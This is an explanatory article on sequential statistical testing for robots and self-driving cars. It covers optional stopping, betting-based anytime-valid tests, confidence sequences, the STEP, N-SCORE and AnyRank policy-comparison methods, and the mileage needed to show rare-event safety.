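Even a well-planned stopping rule distorts the observed failure rate. Suppose 1,000 teams each test an identical robot that fails on 10% of its trips. Each team stops after ten trips if it has seen no failures, and otherwise continues to 20 trips. About 349 teams stop early and report a failure rate of 0%. The other 651 report 12.7% on average. The average of all 1,000 reports is 8.3%, which is below the true rate of 10%.

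The trips themselves were unbiased, so pooling the teams' data would give about 1,651 failures in 16,513 trips, or 10%. The error comes from averaging the teams' reported rates, which gives a short lucky test as much weight as a long unlucky one. Stopping after a set number of failures biases the estimated failure rate upward. If a team tests until its third failure and that comes on trip 21, the raw rate is 3/21, or 14%. J. B. S. Haldane, whose 1945 method Wojton and colleagues list among the early sequential procedures, subtracted one from both numbers. His estimate is correct on average, and here it gives 2/20, or 10%.

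Confidence limits need correcting too. *Physical AI* warns that the usual bounds on a robot's success rate do not support optional stopping. Suppose a team used the ten-or-twenty rule and saw one failure in 20 trips. The ordinary 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 21.6%. To correct it, the team ranks the possible endings from best to worst: ten clean trips, one failure in 20, two in 20, and so on. It then finds the failure rate at which an ending at least as good as its own has a 5% chance, which is 27%. The bound is higher because, under this rule, an unreliable robot needs only ten clean trips to get the best possible result. The team needs to know the stopping rule to calculate this, so it cannot correct the bound after an unplanned stop.

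Choosing the best of several readings produces the same kind of overestimate. In Yu's project, an AI agent spent 27 rounds trying to improve a simulated robot's policy and measured success over 100 attempts at a time. The best reading was 63%, but when Yu tested the policy behind it over 1,200 attempts, it succeeded 56.5% of the time. Simulations showed that the best of 27 such readings is 9.8 percentage points too high on average.

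### Does the stopping rule matter at all?

Many Bayesian statisticians think this approach to stopping rules is mistaken. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is believable about the robot before the test, and uses the results to update it to a posterior. Two teams might test identical robots, one planning exactly 40 trips and the other planning to drive until the first failure. Both robots complete 39 trips and fail on the fortieth.

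The first team calculates that a robot that fails on 10% of trips has an 8.0% chance of at most one failure in 40 trips, so the team's robot does not pass at the 5% level. The second team calculates that such a robot has a 1.6% chance of completing its first 39 trips, so this team's robot passes. The two robots did exactly the same things on the same pavements, and the results differ only because the testers' intentions did.

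A Bayesian would find this absurd. If the robot's failure rate is θ, the probability of this sequence of results is θ(1 − θ)^39 for both teams. According to the likelihood principle, this function contains all the information the data provide about θ, so the two teams should draw the same conclusion. With a prior that treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, both get a 93% probability that θ is below 10%. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* explains that the stopping rule makes some results more common under both hypotheses, so its effect cancels when the testers compare them. The same article accepts that anyone who wants a guaranteed error rate must include the stopping rule, and calls leaving it out "really no better than making up data".

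The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder supported the Bayesian case with a 2014 simulation, which De Heide and Grünwald repeated in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2017). In 40,000 simulated experiments, half with a true null hypothesis, sampling stopped once the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. The odds remained accurate. Among experiments that ended at 10 to 1, for example, the favoured hypothesis was true about ten times as often as the other.

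De Heide and Grünwald object that the simulation drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used. The odds are therefore right on average over that prior, but may be wrong for any particular effect. They repeated the simulation with an imaginary fertiliser that always added 30 centimetres to a crop's average height of one metre. The odds were slightly off with a fixed sample size and badly off with optional stopping, where experiments that stopped early overstated the evidence for the fertiliser.

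Suppose the robot's testers use the even prior and accept the robot as soon as the probability that its failure rate is below 10% reaches 95%. This rule is almost the same as the naive plan of repeated looks. It accepts a robot that has had no failures by trip 28, one by trip 45, two by trip 60, and so on. A robot with a 10% failure rate has a 12% chance of passing by trip 88, and if the testers set no limit on the number of trips, it is certain to pass eventually. The Bayesian promise still holds on average. If robots' failure rates really were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, at most 5% of those accepted would have a failure rate of 10% or more. But if a factory made only robots with a 10% failure rate, every accepted robot would have that rate.

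Bayesians who believe their prior can accept this, but many use a default prior chosen for mathematical convenience. The published version of *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* points out that a popular default prior for the effect in such experiments gives a new fertiliser more than a one-in-twenty chance of adding six metres to a two-metre crop. For yes-or-no results, a standard default, Jeffreys' prior, depends on the stopping rule, so the two 40-trip teams would need different priors. The dispute has continued since, and Tendeiro, Kiers and van Ravenzwaaij (2021) defend optional stopping in *Worked-out examples of the adequacy of Bayesian optional stopping*.

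The two sides are answering different questions. The Bayesians show that testers who trust their prior and know the complete results do not need to know why the test stopped. Their critics show that this does not cap how often a robot at the 10% limit will pass. An operator who has to protect the public, and doesn't know what kind of robots developers will submit, needs that cap. Some measures of evidence satisfy both sides, such as the likelihood ratio in Wald's test. If a robot is at the 10% limit, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 in favour of passing it.

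The likelihood principle also doesn't justify restarting a test or discarding its failures. With the even prior, a Bayesian who sees only the final 29 failure-free trips would put the probability that the robot meets the claim at 96%, but would put it at roughly one half given the full record, which is typically about 20 failures in 200 trips.

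## Can a test stay valid whenever it is stopped?

A test stays valid whenever it is stopped if its measure of evidence rarely gets large by luck, however long the testers watch it. The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is one such measure, so a team that waits for it to reach 20 may look after every trip and stop or continue for any reason. Tests with this property are called anytime-valid. Much of the theory dates from the 1930s to the 1970s, but Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) report in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that it occupied only a small niche until about 2017. They explain the theory through gambling.

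### Betting on the robot

Suppose the testers start with one unit of play money and bet on the robot to succeed, at odds that are fair if it fails on exactly 10% of trips. After each trip they multiply their capital by:

1 + L × (0.10 − X)

X is 1 if the trip failed and 0 if it succeeded, and L is the size of the bet. A success multiplies the capital by 1 + 0.10L, and a failure multiplies it by 1 − 0.90L. L can be anything from 0 to 10/9, because a failure on a larger bet would leave the testers in debt.

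If the robot's true failure rate is θ, the average multiplier is:

(1 − θ)(1 + 0.10L) + θ(1 − 0.90L) = 1 + L × (0.10 − θ)

When θ is 0.10, this equals 1, so the testers break even on average. When θ is higher, the value falls below 1 and they lose on average. They can expect to make money only if the robot fails on fewer than 10% of trips, and the operator wants to know whether it does. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) compares this kind of evidence to a one-dollar ticket that nobody should expect to profit from if the null hypothesis is true. If the ticket pays out 20 dollars, the null may be false.

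If the robot fails on at least 10% of trips, the testers can't raise their average capital above 1 by choosing when to stop. Similarly, a gambler in a fair casino who leaves as soon as they are ahead will often go home with a small profit, but occasional large losses cancel out these gains. Because the limit holds for every stopping rule, the capital is an e-process.

### Why the testers wait for 20

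In 1939 Jean Ville proved a limit on how often a gambler in such a game gets rich:

probability that the capital ever reaches 1/alpha ≤ alpha

By Ville's inequality, the testers' capital reaches 20 in at most 5% of tests of a bad robot. This follows from the limit of 1 on their average final capital. If their capital reached 20 in more than 5% of tests, they could stop each of those tests at that moment. Their average final capital would then be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, even if every other test ended with nothing, which would break the limit. With alpha at 5%, the testers therefore accept the robot when their capital reaches 20.

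A fixed-sample test applied after every trip is certain to pass a 10% robot eventually. With the betting rule, the same robot has at least a 95% chance of never passing, however long the test runs.

The argument requires only that a bad robot's chance of failing on the next trip, given everything that has happened so far, is at least 10%. The trips don't have to be independent or have a constant failure rate. The requirement is met if testers draw trips at random from the operational profile and the robot and the town stay the same, but it may not hold if they start with the easy streets.

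### Cautious and reckless bets

With L = 5/9, a success multiplies the capital by 1.056 and a failure halves it. These are the multipliers from the robot's SPRT, so the capital is the likelihood ratio for a 5% failure rate against a 10% failure rate. The capital reaches 20 after 56 straight successes.

With the largest possible bet, L = 10/9, each success multiplies the capital by 1.111, and the capital reaches 20 after 29 successes. A single failure reduces it to zero, and no later successes can restore it, so this test is the same as the 29-trip plan. Ramdas and colleagues call such a bet "betting the farm" and advise against it.

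Every bet corresponds to a guess about the robot's failure rate:

L = (0.10 − guess) / 0.09

Setting L = 5/9 amounts to guessing that the robot fails on 5% of trips, and setting L = 10/9 amounts to guessing that it never fails. The capital grows fastest in the long run when the guess is right. With L = 5/9, a robot that fails on 5% of trips passes after about 180 trips on average. A robot that fails on 1% passes after about 65, but it would need only about 43 with L = 1, the bet that matches its failure rate.

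A bet that is too large can keep a good robot from passing. With L = 1, each failure takes 90% of the capital, and a robot that fails on 5% of trips has only about an even chance of ever passing. With L = 5/9, a robot that fails on 8% of trips has only about a 40% chance of ever passing, even though it meets the operator's claim.

### Learning how much to bet

Testers who don't know the failure rate can split their money between several bets. If they put half a unit on L = 5/9 and half on L = 10/9, a robot that never fails passes on trip 34. After a failure, only the bet on L = 5/9 has money left, and it must reach 20 on its own.

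They can also change the bet as the results come in. One simple rule is to pretend that the robot had already made 20 trips with one failure, which is the developers' hoped-for 5%, and then to update the guess after every real trip:

guess = (failures so far + 1) / (trips so far + 20)

The guess is never zero, so the testers never bet everything. If it rises above 10%, they bet nothing until it falls again. The table shows the trip on which each strategy reaches 20:

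| Failures so far | L = 5/9 | L = 10/9 | Half on each | Learned bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 29 | 34 | 40 |
| 1 | 70 | never | 83 | 64 |
| 2 | 84 | never | 96 | 84 |
| 3 | 97 | never | 110 | 103 |
| 4 | 111 | never | 124 | 121 |

(The last column assumes that the guess stays at or below 10% throughout.)

The learned bet keeps the 5% guarantee because the average multiplier is at most 1 for every permitted L. The testers can choose L by any method, including a hunch or a neural network, as long as they do so before the next trip.

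If they chose L after seeing the result, the guarantee would no longer hold. They could claim to have bet 10/9 on every success and nothing on every failure. Their capital would never fall, and any robot would pass after its 29th success, even one that failed on half its trips. Ramdas and colleagues warn of a subtler version they call "e-hacking", in which an analyst tries many betting strategies on the same data and reports the most profitable.

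A team that tests several systems and picks the best-looking one also needs a correction. *Mitigating the Winner's Curse While Controlling Multiplicity* (2026) simulates drug trials that compare six doses with a control, where no dose beats the control by more than the required margin. Without a correction for choosing the best dose, 7.26% of 60,000 trials ended in a wrong approval. A simple correction is to raise the threshold in proportion to the number of comparisons. A team that tests six versions of the robot's software at an overall alpha of 5% would wait for a capital of 120 instead of 20.

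Capital can also carry over from one test to the next. Suppose winter ends the robot's trials when the capital stands at 4. In spring, another team can continue from 4 and needs only a fivefold gain. That team may base its decision to continue on the winter results. Grünwald and colleagues call this optional continuation and show that it preserves the limit on false acceptances. But the team can't go back to one unit after a bad winter, because that would be the same as restarting a failed test and hiding the failures.

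### From a verdict to a running estimate

The bets so far have all been against a 10% failure rate. To estimate the rate, the testers can play a separate game against every possible value from 0 to 100%, and rule out each value when its game reaches a capital of 20. The values that remain after each trip form a confidence sequence. By Ville's inequality, the game against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so there is at least a 95% chance that the testers never rule out the true rate. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) sets out this method step by step.

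An ordinary confidence interval promises less. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) locates the difference in the position of the words "for all":

- Confidence interval: for each trip number chosen in advance, the interval after that trip has a 95% chance of containing the true rate.
- Confidence sequence: there is a 95% chance that the intervals after all trips contain the true rate.

A team can therefore publish its confidence sequence after every trip and stop whenever it likes.

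One way to build the sequence is to spread the money in each game evenly over all possible guesses. Ramdas and colleagues give a Bayesian shortcut for this. Testers start with a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, update it in the usual way, and rule out any rate whose probability density has dropped to a twentieth of its starting value or less. This rule, unlike the ordinary Bayesian one, limits errors for every true failure rate, even if the prior is wrong.

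In the earlier SPRT example, the robot passed on trip 96 with three failures. At that point, the evenly spread confidence sequence runs from 0.2% to 13.4%, while the ordinary 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.9%. The ordinary interval excludes 10%, but it isn't valid for a test that stopped because the record looked good.

Part of the extra width comes from spreading the money over so many guesses. By trip 96, the L = 5/9 bet against 10% had grown to 19.1, while evenly spread money had grown to only 1.3 because much of it had been placed on guesses such as 40% or 80%.

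A single fixed bet has the opposite weakness. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues explain in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) that a confidence sequence built from an SPRT never narrows to a point, however much data the testers collect. The SPRT's bet suits one gap between the true rate and the rate under test and is too large for smaller gaps, as with the 8% robot. Either spreading the money over many bets or learning the bet from the results solves this problem.

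### Giving partial credit

The betting argument also works when X is any score from 0 to 1, such as 0 for a perfect delivery, 0.25 for a parcel left at the gate and 1 for a parcel that never arrives. With L = 5/9, the parcel at the gate reduces the testers' capital by about 8% instead of half. Robot researchers can use such scores to learn more from each run. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar product of bets to compare two robot policies.

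Wald's test needs a formula for the probability of every possible result, which is easy to write down for successes and failures but often not for partial scores. The betting test needs only a bounded score and a claim about its average. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also prove that this form of betting is fully general for scores between 0 and 1. Every process that starts at 1, never goes negative and is fair whenever the average score equals a given value is a product of factors 1 + L × (value − X), one for each trial, where X is the trial's score and L is fixed before that trial.

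With this score, however, passing would show only that the robot's average loss per trip is below 0.10. If the robot left many parcels at the gate, more than 10% might still not reach the right door.

### What the freedom costs

Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary intervals from the same data, by a factor of between 1.5 and 2 according to Ramdas and colleagues. The robot's was about 1.6 times as wide. Howard and colleagues built one that stayed no more than twice as wide as the usual interval while the sample size grew 100,000-fold.

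The same disadvantage appears as lower power when a test has a deadline. Suppose the robot can make at most 300 trips. A fixed-sample test that allows 21 failures passes a robot that fails on 5% of trips about 95% of the time. The bet with L = 5/9 passes the same robot only about 85% of the time by trip 300, although it uses about 165 trips on average.

This is because betting tests need more extreme data to reject the null hypothesis, as Bon and Robert (2024) note in *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"*. Betting tests compare better when there is no deadline. Ramdas and colleagues point out that if testers stop as soon as they can, they often need about as many observations on average as a fixed-sample test of equal power, or fewer.

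The betting rule also has no way to reject a robot, so it sets no limit on false rejections. If the testing budget runs out when the capital is at 3, the testers have failed to show that the robot is good, but that doesn't show it is bad. To be able to reject the robot, they can play a second game against the hypothesis that it fails on 5% of trips or fewer, and reject the robot when the capital in that game reaches 20.

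The natural bet in the second game doubles the capital after a failure and multiplies it by 0.947 after a success. It is the reciprocal of the L = 5/9 bet, so the two games together are the SPRT with limits of 20 and 1/20. By Ville's inequality, both error probabilities are then at most 5%, whereas with Wald's approximate limits they can slightly exceed 5%.

### Which design suits which test?

If a team can score each trip before the next one, has two specific failure rates in mind and can tolerate an occasional long test, the SPRT is the quickest choice on average. The team can also stop the test early without raising the risk of a false acceptance, as long as it treats the unfinished result as undecided.

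Group-sequential designs are usually better when the dates of the looks and the maximum number of trips are known in advance. In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated medical trials with 20 equally spaced looks. A group-sequential design detected a real benefit 86.1% of the time and a betting test 72.3%, with about the same average number of patients. When they looked after every result instead, the betting test did better. The group-sequential guarantee covers only the planned schedule, so an extra look or an extension needs its own correction.

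Betting tests are most useful when nobody can predict the schedule. Sokolova and Sokolov give the example of REMAP-CAP, a pneumonia trial that began enrolling COVID-19 patients within two days of the pandemic declaration and eventually included more than 24,000 patients in 15 countries. Robot tests can also be interrupted by broken hardware or bad weather, or extended when there is an unexpected chance to continue. Betting tests also suit comparisons of many systems in which earlier results determine which system to run next. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses them to rank robot policies. But Sokolova and Sokolov warn that a carelessly chosen bet can leave a test with very little power, so they advise simulating the test beforehand.

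For tests with a maximum length, a recent method avoids most of the loss of power. In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) start from an ordinary fixed-sample test. After each result, they calculate the probability that the finished test would reject the null hypothesis, assuming the null is true for all the remaining data. They stop as soon as this probability is high enough.

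Suppose the robot's fixed-sample test is again 300 trips with at most 21 failures, which a robot that fails 10% of its trips would pass about 4.6% of the time. If the robot has failed six times in the first 200 trips, it will pass unless it fails at least 16 times in the last 100. Even with a 10% failure rate, it would have a 96% chance of passing from there. If the testers' threshold is 95%, they can accept it at once. With seven failures, the chance would be 93%, and they would continue.

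This is safe because of Ville's inequality. The predicted probability starts at 4.6% and, for a 10% robot, stays the same on average from trip to trip. The chance that it ever reaches 95% is therefore at most 4.6/95, or just under 5%. Holmes and Walker set the threshold by simulation, which is a little more efficient and also works for tests where the prediction doesn't stay the same on average.

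In their main example, the fixed-sample test had a power of 0.90, and the new method had 0.91 with a maximum sample about 2% larger. A typical betting test cut off at that maximum had a power of 0.44. When the null hypothesis was false, early stopping often saved about a quarter of the observations. They also reanalysed a trial of aspirin in 19,397 stroke patients and found that it could have stopped after 7 of the 15 months they analysed.

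The method requires the team to choose a maximum number of trips in advance. If the robot reaches trip 300 with 22 failures, the test ends, whereas a team using a betting test can keep its remaining capital and continue testing.

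## How many robot trials have sequential tests saved?

Robotics laboratories have begun to use sequential tests, mostly to compare one learned policy with another. For example, a researcher might change the training data or the network behind a robot arm, then test whether the new policy succeeds more often than the old one. The robot performs everyday manipulation tasks, such as folding a towel or putting a carrot on a plate, and a comparison usually uses 10 to 60 trials of each policy. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, found that papers on robot hands typically report only 10 to 20 real trials per condition, without confidence intervals.

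Comparing two policies takes more trials than checking one against a fixed limit, because both success rates are unknown. Suppose the delivery robot's developers want to show that new software with a 5% failure rate is better than old software with a 10% rate. With false-positive and false-negative rates of 5%, a fixed-sample comparison needs about 600 trips with each version. Testing the new version against a fixed limit of 10% takes about 300 trips in all. A comparison with 10 to 60 trials can detect only large differences.

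### STEP: a table worked out in advance

STEP, which Snyder and colleagues published in 2025, compares two policies using trials scored as success or failure. The researcher first chooses the allowed chance of a false verdict, say 5%, and the maximum number of trials per policy. A computer then marks every tally of successes that could occur after each round as "new policy better", "old policy better" or "continue". During the experiment, the researcher runs each policy once per round and looks up the resulting tally.

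The computer builds this table one round at a time:

1. It imagines two equally good policies, since these are the likeliest to fool the test, and repeats the calculation for about 100 different success rates.
2. For each success rate, it works out the probability of reaching each tally without having stopped earlier.
3. It marks as many tallies as it can as "new policy better", while keeping the total chance of a false verdict so far below a limit at every success rate.
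4. It carries the unmarked tallies forward to the next round.

The limit rises evenly, as in the simplest error-spending plan for batch designs. With 5% spread over 200 rounds, it grows by 0.025 percentage points per round and reaches 0.125% after round five. If the new policy has succeeded in all five rounds and the old one has failed in all five, the probability of that result from two equally good policies is at most 1 in 1,024, or 0.098%, which is within the limit. A lead of four to nil can occur by luck with probability 1 in 256, or 0.39%, which exceeds the limit.

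In one experiment, Snyder and colleagues compared an early and a late version of a policy for folding a towel. Over 50 trials each, the early version succeeded 56% of the time and the late one 92%. STEP would have reached a decision after 21 trials of each version with the maximum set at 200, and after 23 with it set at 500, so allowing for a longer test would have added only two trials per version.

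On the carrot task, two publicly available robot models, Octo and OpenVLA, succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, and no sequential method reached a verdict on which was better. If those were the true success rates, even a test designed with knowledge of them would have about a 50% chance of reaching a verdict with 200 trials per model, and an 80% chance with 500. The number of trials needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between success rates, so a gap of 8 percentage points takes about 20 times as many trials as a gap of 36.

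On the towel task, STEP saved no trials compared with earlier sequential methods. A betting test and a version of Lai's method each needed 20. STEP's best result came from a simulated block-stacking task on which one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded 3% of the time. In the first version of the paper, STEP needed 199 trials per policy and the best alternative needed 329, a saving of 40%. In the current version, STEP needs 225, which lowers the saving to 32%.

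Each of those figures comes from a single sequence of results, and stopping times vary considerably by chance. For the first version, Snyder and colleagues also generated 400 new sequences with the same success rates. On these, STEP averaged 266 trials compared with 328, a saving of 19%.

### N-SCORE: betting on partial credit

A policy that completes nine-tenths of a task and one that never moves both count as failures. N-SCORE, which Snyder and colleagues published in March 2026, uses scores between 0 and 1 to capture the difference. It is a betting test in which the testers multiply their capital after each round by:

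1 + L × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

The average multiplier is at most 1 if the new policy is no better, so the rules of the delivery robot's betting test apply here too. The testers choose the bet L (here between 0 and 1) before each round and declare the new policy better when the capital reaches 20.

Suppose the new policy completes six of eight steps in laying a breakfast table and the old one completes four. With L = 0.5, the capital grows by a factor of 1.125. If the scores are reversed in the next round, it shrinks by a factor of 0.875. The policies are now level, but the capital has fallen to 0.984 of its starting value. When results fluctuate like this, larger bets lose more capital. N-SCORE sorts the past scores into bins, estimates how often each policy earns each score, and picks the bet that should make the capital grow fastest.

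Snyder and colleagues tried the method on data from the LBM 1.0 study, which the Toyota Research Institute reported in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025). A large behavior model is a policy trained on many tasks. In blind, randomised trials, the team compared such policies with ones trained on a single task. Each hardware comparison had 50 trials per policy, and the testers wrote the scoring rules for partial credit beforehand. The table shows how many trials per policy each sequential test would have needed:

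| Hardware task | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Set up breakfast | 15 | 12 |
| Clear counter | 23 | 16 |
| Cut apple | undecided after 50 | 29 |
| Clean litter | undecided after 50 | 36 |
| Bike rotor | undecided after 50 | undecided after 50 |
| Total runs, both policies | 376 | 286 |

For the breakfast task, N-SCORE would have needed 12 trials of each policy to find that the pretrained policy was better, or 24 runs instead of 100. Across all five tasks, it would have saved 43% of the 500 runs in the original plan, and 24% compared with STEP.

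The larger savings in the paper's abstract, up to 70% and 50%, come from five simulated tasks. N-SCORE needed 598 runs on those tasks, compared with the 2,000 planned and the 1,280 that STEP needed.

Most of this gain comes from partial credit and early stopping. With the same scores, the older betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas needed 604 runs in simulation and only 260 on hardware, fewer than N-SCORE. STEP is more efficient than N-SCORE with success-or-failure results. On artificial data of that kind, it took 95 trials on average, against about 120.

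N-SCORE's way of choosing bets did help with data from RoboArena, a project in which seven institutions run blind comparisons of general-purpose policies on real robots. N-SCORE separated four policies after 1,419 runs. The older betting method used 1,881 runs and couldn't separate two of them. STEP, using success or failure from the same runs, used 1,979 and also failed to separate two policies.

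### AnyRank: ranking many policies

Ranking four policies takes six pairwise comparisons, ranking seven takes 21, and ranking 15 takes 105. If a team allowed a 5% chance of error in each of 21 independent comparisons between equally good policies, it would have about a two in three chance of at least one false verdict. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error equally among the comparisons, so each one needs more trials.

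AnyRank, which Badithela and colleagues published in October 2026, moves the allowed error from decided comparisons to undecided ones. If a team ranks three policies and allows a 10% chance of any mistake in the ranking, each of the three comparisons starts with a third of the 10%, so its capital must reach 30. When one comparison ends, its share passes to the other two, which then have 5% each and need a capital of 20. When only one comparison remains, it has the full 10% and needs a capital of 10.

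This doesn't raise the chance of an incorrect ranking. A correct verdict leaves its share of the allowed error unused, so another comparison can use it. If a verdict was wrong, the ranking already contains a mistake, so a second one can't raise the chance of having at least one. The team can give larger starting shares to pairs that simulations suggest will be easy to separate, as long as it sets the shares before the real trials begin.

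AnyRank also chooses which policy to run next. It prioritises the undecided comparison with the largest share of the allowed error and, within that pair, the policy with fewer trials so far. As the easy comparisons are decided, the allowed error and the trials shift to the close ones. If the tests have shown that A beats B and B beats C, AnyRank concludes without further trials that A beats C.

On four RoboArena policies, with 20 earlier trials of each to set the starting shares, AnyRank produced a complete ranking with about half as many hardware trials as a sequential test with the Bonferroni correction. The savings were usually smaller on artificial data:

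| Number of policies | Maximum trials per policy | AnyRank: trials (pairs decided) | Bonferroni: trials (pairs decided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 1,102 (9 of 10) | 1,170 (9 of 10) |
| 10 | 500 | 2,480 (44 of 45) | 2,855 (43 of 45) |
| 10 | 5,000 | 3,259 (45 of 45) | 5,191 (45 of 45) |
| 20 | 500 | 9,075 (182 of 190) | 9,220 (175 of 190) |

With seven RoboArena policies, even all the available data gave only a partial ranking. Three policies had average scores between 41.9% and 43.0%, and AnyRank left them tied. (It would also treat an exact tie less strictly than other cases. If two policies were equally good, the chance of wrongly ordering them could be twice the stated error, though Badithela and colleagues consider exact equality very unlikely.)

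RoboArena's own leaderboard always gives a complete order. It uses a Bradley-Terry model, which converts head-to-head results into ratings, much like those in chess. Badithela and colleagues show that such a model can put policies in the wrong order no matter how much data it has. Suppose one policy scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 in the rest, averaging 0.70, while another always scores 0.8 or 0.9, averaging 0.85. The first policy gets the higher rating because it wins 70% of their comparisons, even though its average score is lower.

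### What an "up to" figure depends on

The percentage of trials saved depends on the size of the fixed batch used for comparison. Stopping the breakfast comparison after 12 trials saves 76% of a 50-trial plan but only 40% of a 20-trial plan. In one of Snyder and colleagues' simulated tests, N-SCORE distinguished two learning algorithms after eight of the 1,000 trials planned for each. It saved over 99% of the trials, mainly because 1,000 were far too many for such an easy comparison. It is fairer to compare a sequential test with a fixed-sample test that has the same error rates. By that standard, Wald's test saved about 45% of the delivery robot's trips when the robot was as good as its developers hoped.

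Almost all the savings are also hypothetical. The researchers completed the trials first, then calculated when each test would have stopped. Snyder and colleagues report one real saving. In an additional carrot experiment, they planned up to 200 trials per policy, but when they analysed the results after 150, every sequential method had already reached a decision, so they stopped and saved 50 hardware runs. STEP would have stopped after 61 trials per policy, so checking sooner would have saved more.

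### Better than a rival, but how good?

These tests show which policy is better, but the better one may still be poor. The best of the seven RoboArena policies earned only 46% of the available credit. The 12 trials in the breakfast comparison could not have shown that a policy fails less than 10% of the time, even if all 12 had succeeded, because showing that at the 5% significance level takes 29 trials without a failure.

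The towel-folding policy that won its comparison failed in four of its 50 trials. If we treat the trials as independent draws, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 17%, which is above the delivery robot's 10% limit. The trials also covered only five starting positions, ten trials at each, so they provide little evidence about any others.

N-SCORE's error guarantee is also easy to misread. As printed, the main theorem limits the chance that a declared winner is no better than its rival. The appendix proves only the usual guarantee, which limits how often the test picks the new policy when that policy is no better.

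The guarantees also depend on how testers draw the trials. STEP's table assumes that the two policies' results in each round are independent. In RoboArena, testers run every policy in one scene before moving to the next, so a difficult scene can affect all their results. As a strict correction, Snyder and colleagues suggest keeping only one randomly chosen policy's score from each scene. With four policies, that would discard three-quarters of the data.

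N-SCORE doesn't need such a large correction for shared scenes alone. The average difference between two scores equals the difference between their averages, even if the scores are related. As long as the testers draw each new scene at random, the average multiplier is still at most 1 when the new policy is no better. Changes over time, such as someone knocking a camera out of place, are a separate problem. Badithela and colleagues checked the data for 34 policies and found no significant drift.

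A verdict also applies only to the conditions under which the trials were run. Snyder and colleagues tested a policy that had learned to wipe up a spill with a white towel. It succeeded in 82% of trials with that towel and 40% with a green one.

A change in conditions can even reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose the delivery robot's old software fails on 12% of trips in any weather, while its new software fails on 4% of dry trips and 20% of wet ones. In a town where 80% of trips are dry, the new software is better, with an overall failure rate of 7.2%. In a town where only 40% are dry, its failure rate rises to 13.6%, and the old software is better.

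## Does stopping early help when failures are very rare?

The delivery robot's operator can tolerate a missing parcel on nearly one trip in ten. Suppose the operator also requires fewer than one collision with a pedestrian per 100,000 trips. If the robot is safe, early stopping can't make the collision test short, because showing such a low rate takes a very long record of trips.

To see why, take any test that keeps false acceptances to 5% or less, and suppose it passes a robot after *n* trips without a collision. A robot whose collision rate is exactly at the limit, *p*, completes *n* clean trips with probability (1 − p)^n, and it passes whenever it does. This probability therefore can't exceed 5%:

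(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which means that n is at least about 3/p

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20. The exact calculation gives 29 trips for a limit of 10% and about 300,000 trips for a limit of one in 100,000.

The argument relies on only one property of the stopping rule, that it passes the robot after *n* clean trips. The floor of 3/p therefore applies equally to the SPRT, group-sequential designs and betting tests. A collision can't help a robot pass sooner either, except under perverse rules that favour robots with collisions or pass some robots at random.

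In the betting test, for example, even the largest permitted bet gains only 0.001% per clean trip at this limit, so the testers would need about 300,000 clean trips to bring their capital to 20.

Unsafe robots are much quicker to identify. A robot that hits a pedestrian on one trip in 1,000 has its first collision after 1,000 trips on average. A team that requires no collisions can stop testing at that point, after 0.3% of the planned trips.

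### 275 million miles without a death

Road deaths are even rarer. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the floor is 3/(1.09 × 10^−8), or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

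Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distances for more demanding claims and more common events, all at 95% confidence:

| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than the human rate, after a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
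| Rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles would be enough only for a lucky fleet or an extremely safe one. A fleet with half the human death rate has a 22% chance of driving that far without a death, and even a fleet with a tenth of the human rate has only a 74% chance. A plan that allowed one death would need 435 million miles. (These calculations treat deaths as independent events, although one crash can kill several people.)

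### A sequential test of the death rate

A sequential test can allow for deaths without fixing their number in advance. Suppose the testers use an SPRT to compare the human rate with half of it, with both error rates at 5%. Deaths can happen at any point along a mile, so they use the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate. The log of the likelihood ratio is then:

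log R = 0.00545 × (millions of miles) − 0.693 × (deaths)

The limits are plus and minus 2.944, as in the robot's SPRT. If there are no deaths, the fleet passes after about 540 million miles, and each death adds another 127 million miles.

If the fleet has half the human rate, log R rises by an average of 0.00167 per million miles, and the test takes about 1.6 billion miles. About nine people would die during that test. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates needs about 2.9 billion miles, so the sequential test saves about 45% of the miles, as it did for the delivery robot.

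Even if no deaths occur, this SPRT needs twice the minimum distance, because it compares the human rate with a better rate that is still above zero. Each mile without a death provides only half as much evidence as it would if the test compared the human rate with zero.

The test would be much shorter if the testers compared the human rate with a rate one-tenth as high. A fleet with no failures would then pass after 300 million miles, and a fleet that achieved the lower rate would need less than 400 million on average. But a fleet with half the human rate would pass only about a third of the time.

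The original SPRT would reject a dangerous fleet far sooner. A fleet with ten times the human death rate would usually fail after five deaths, or about 46 million miles.

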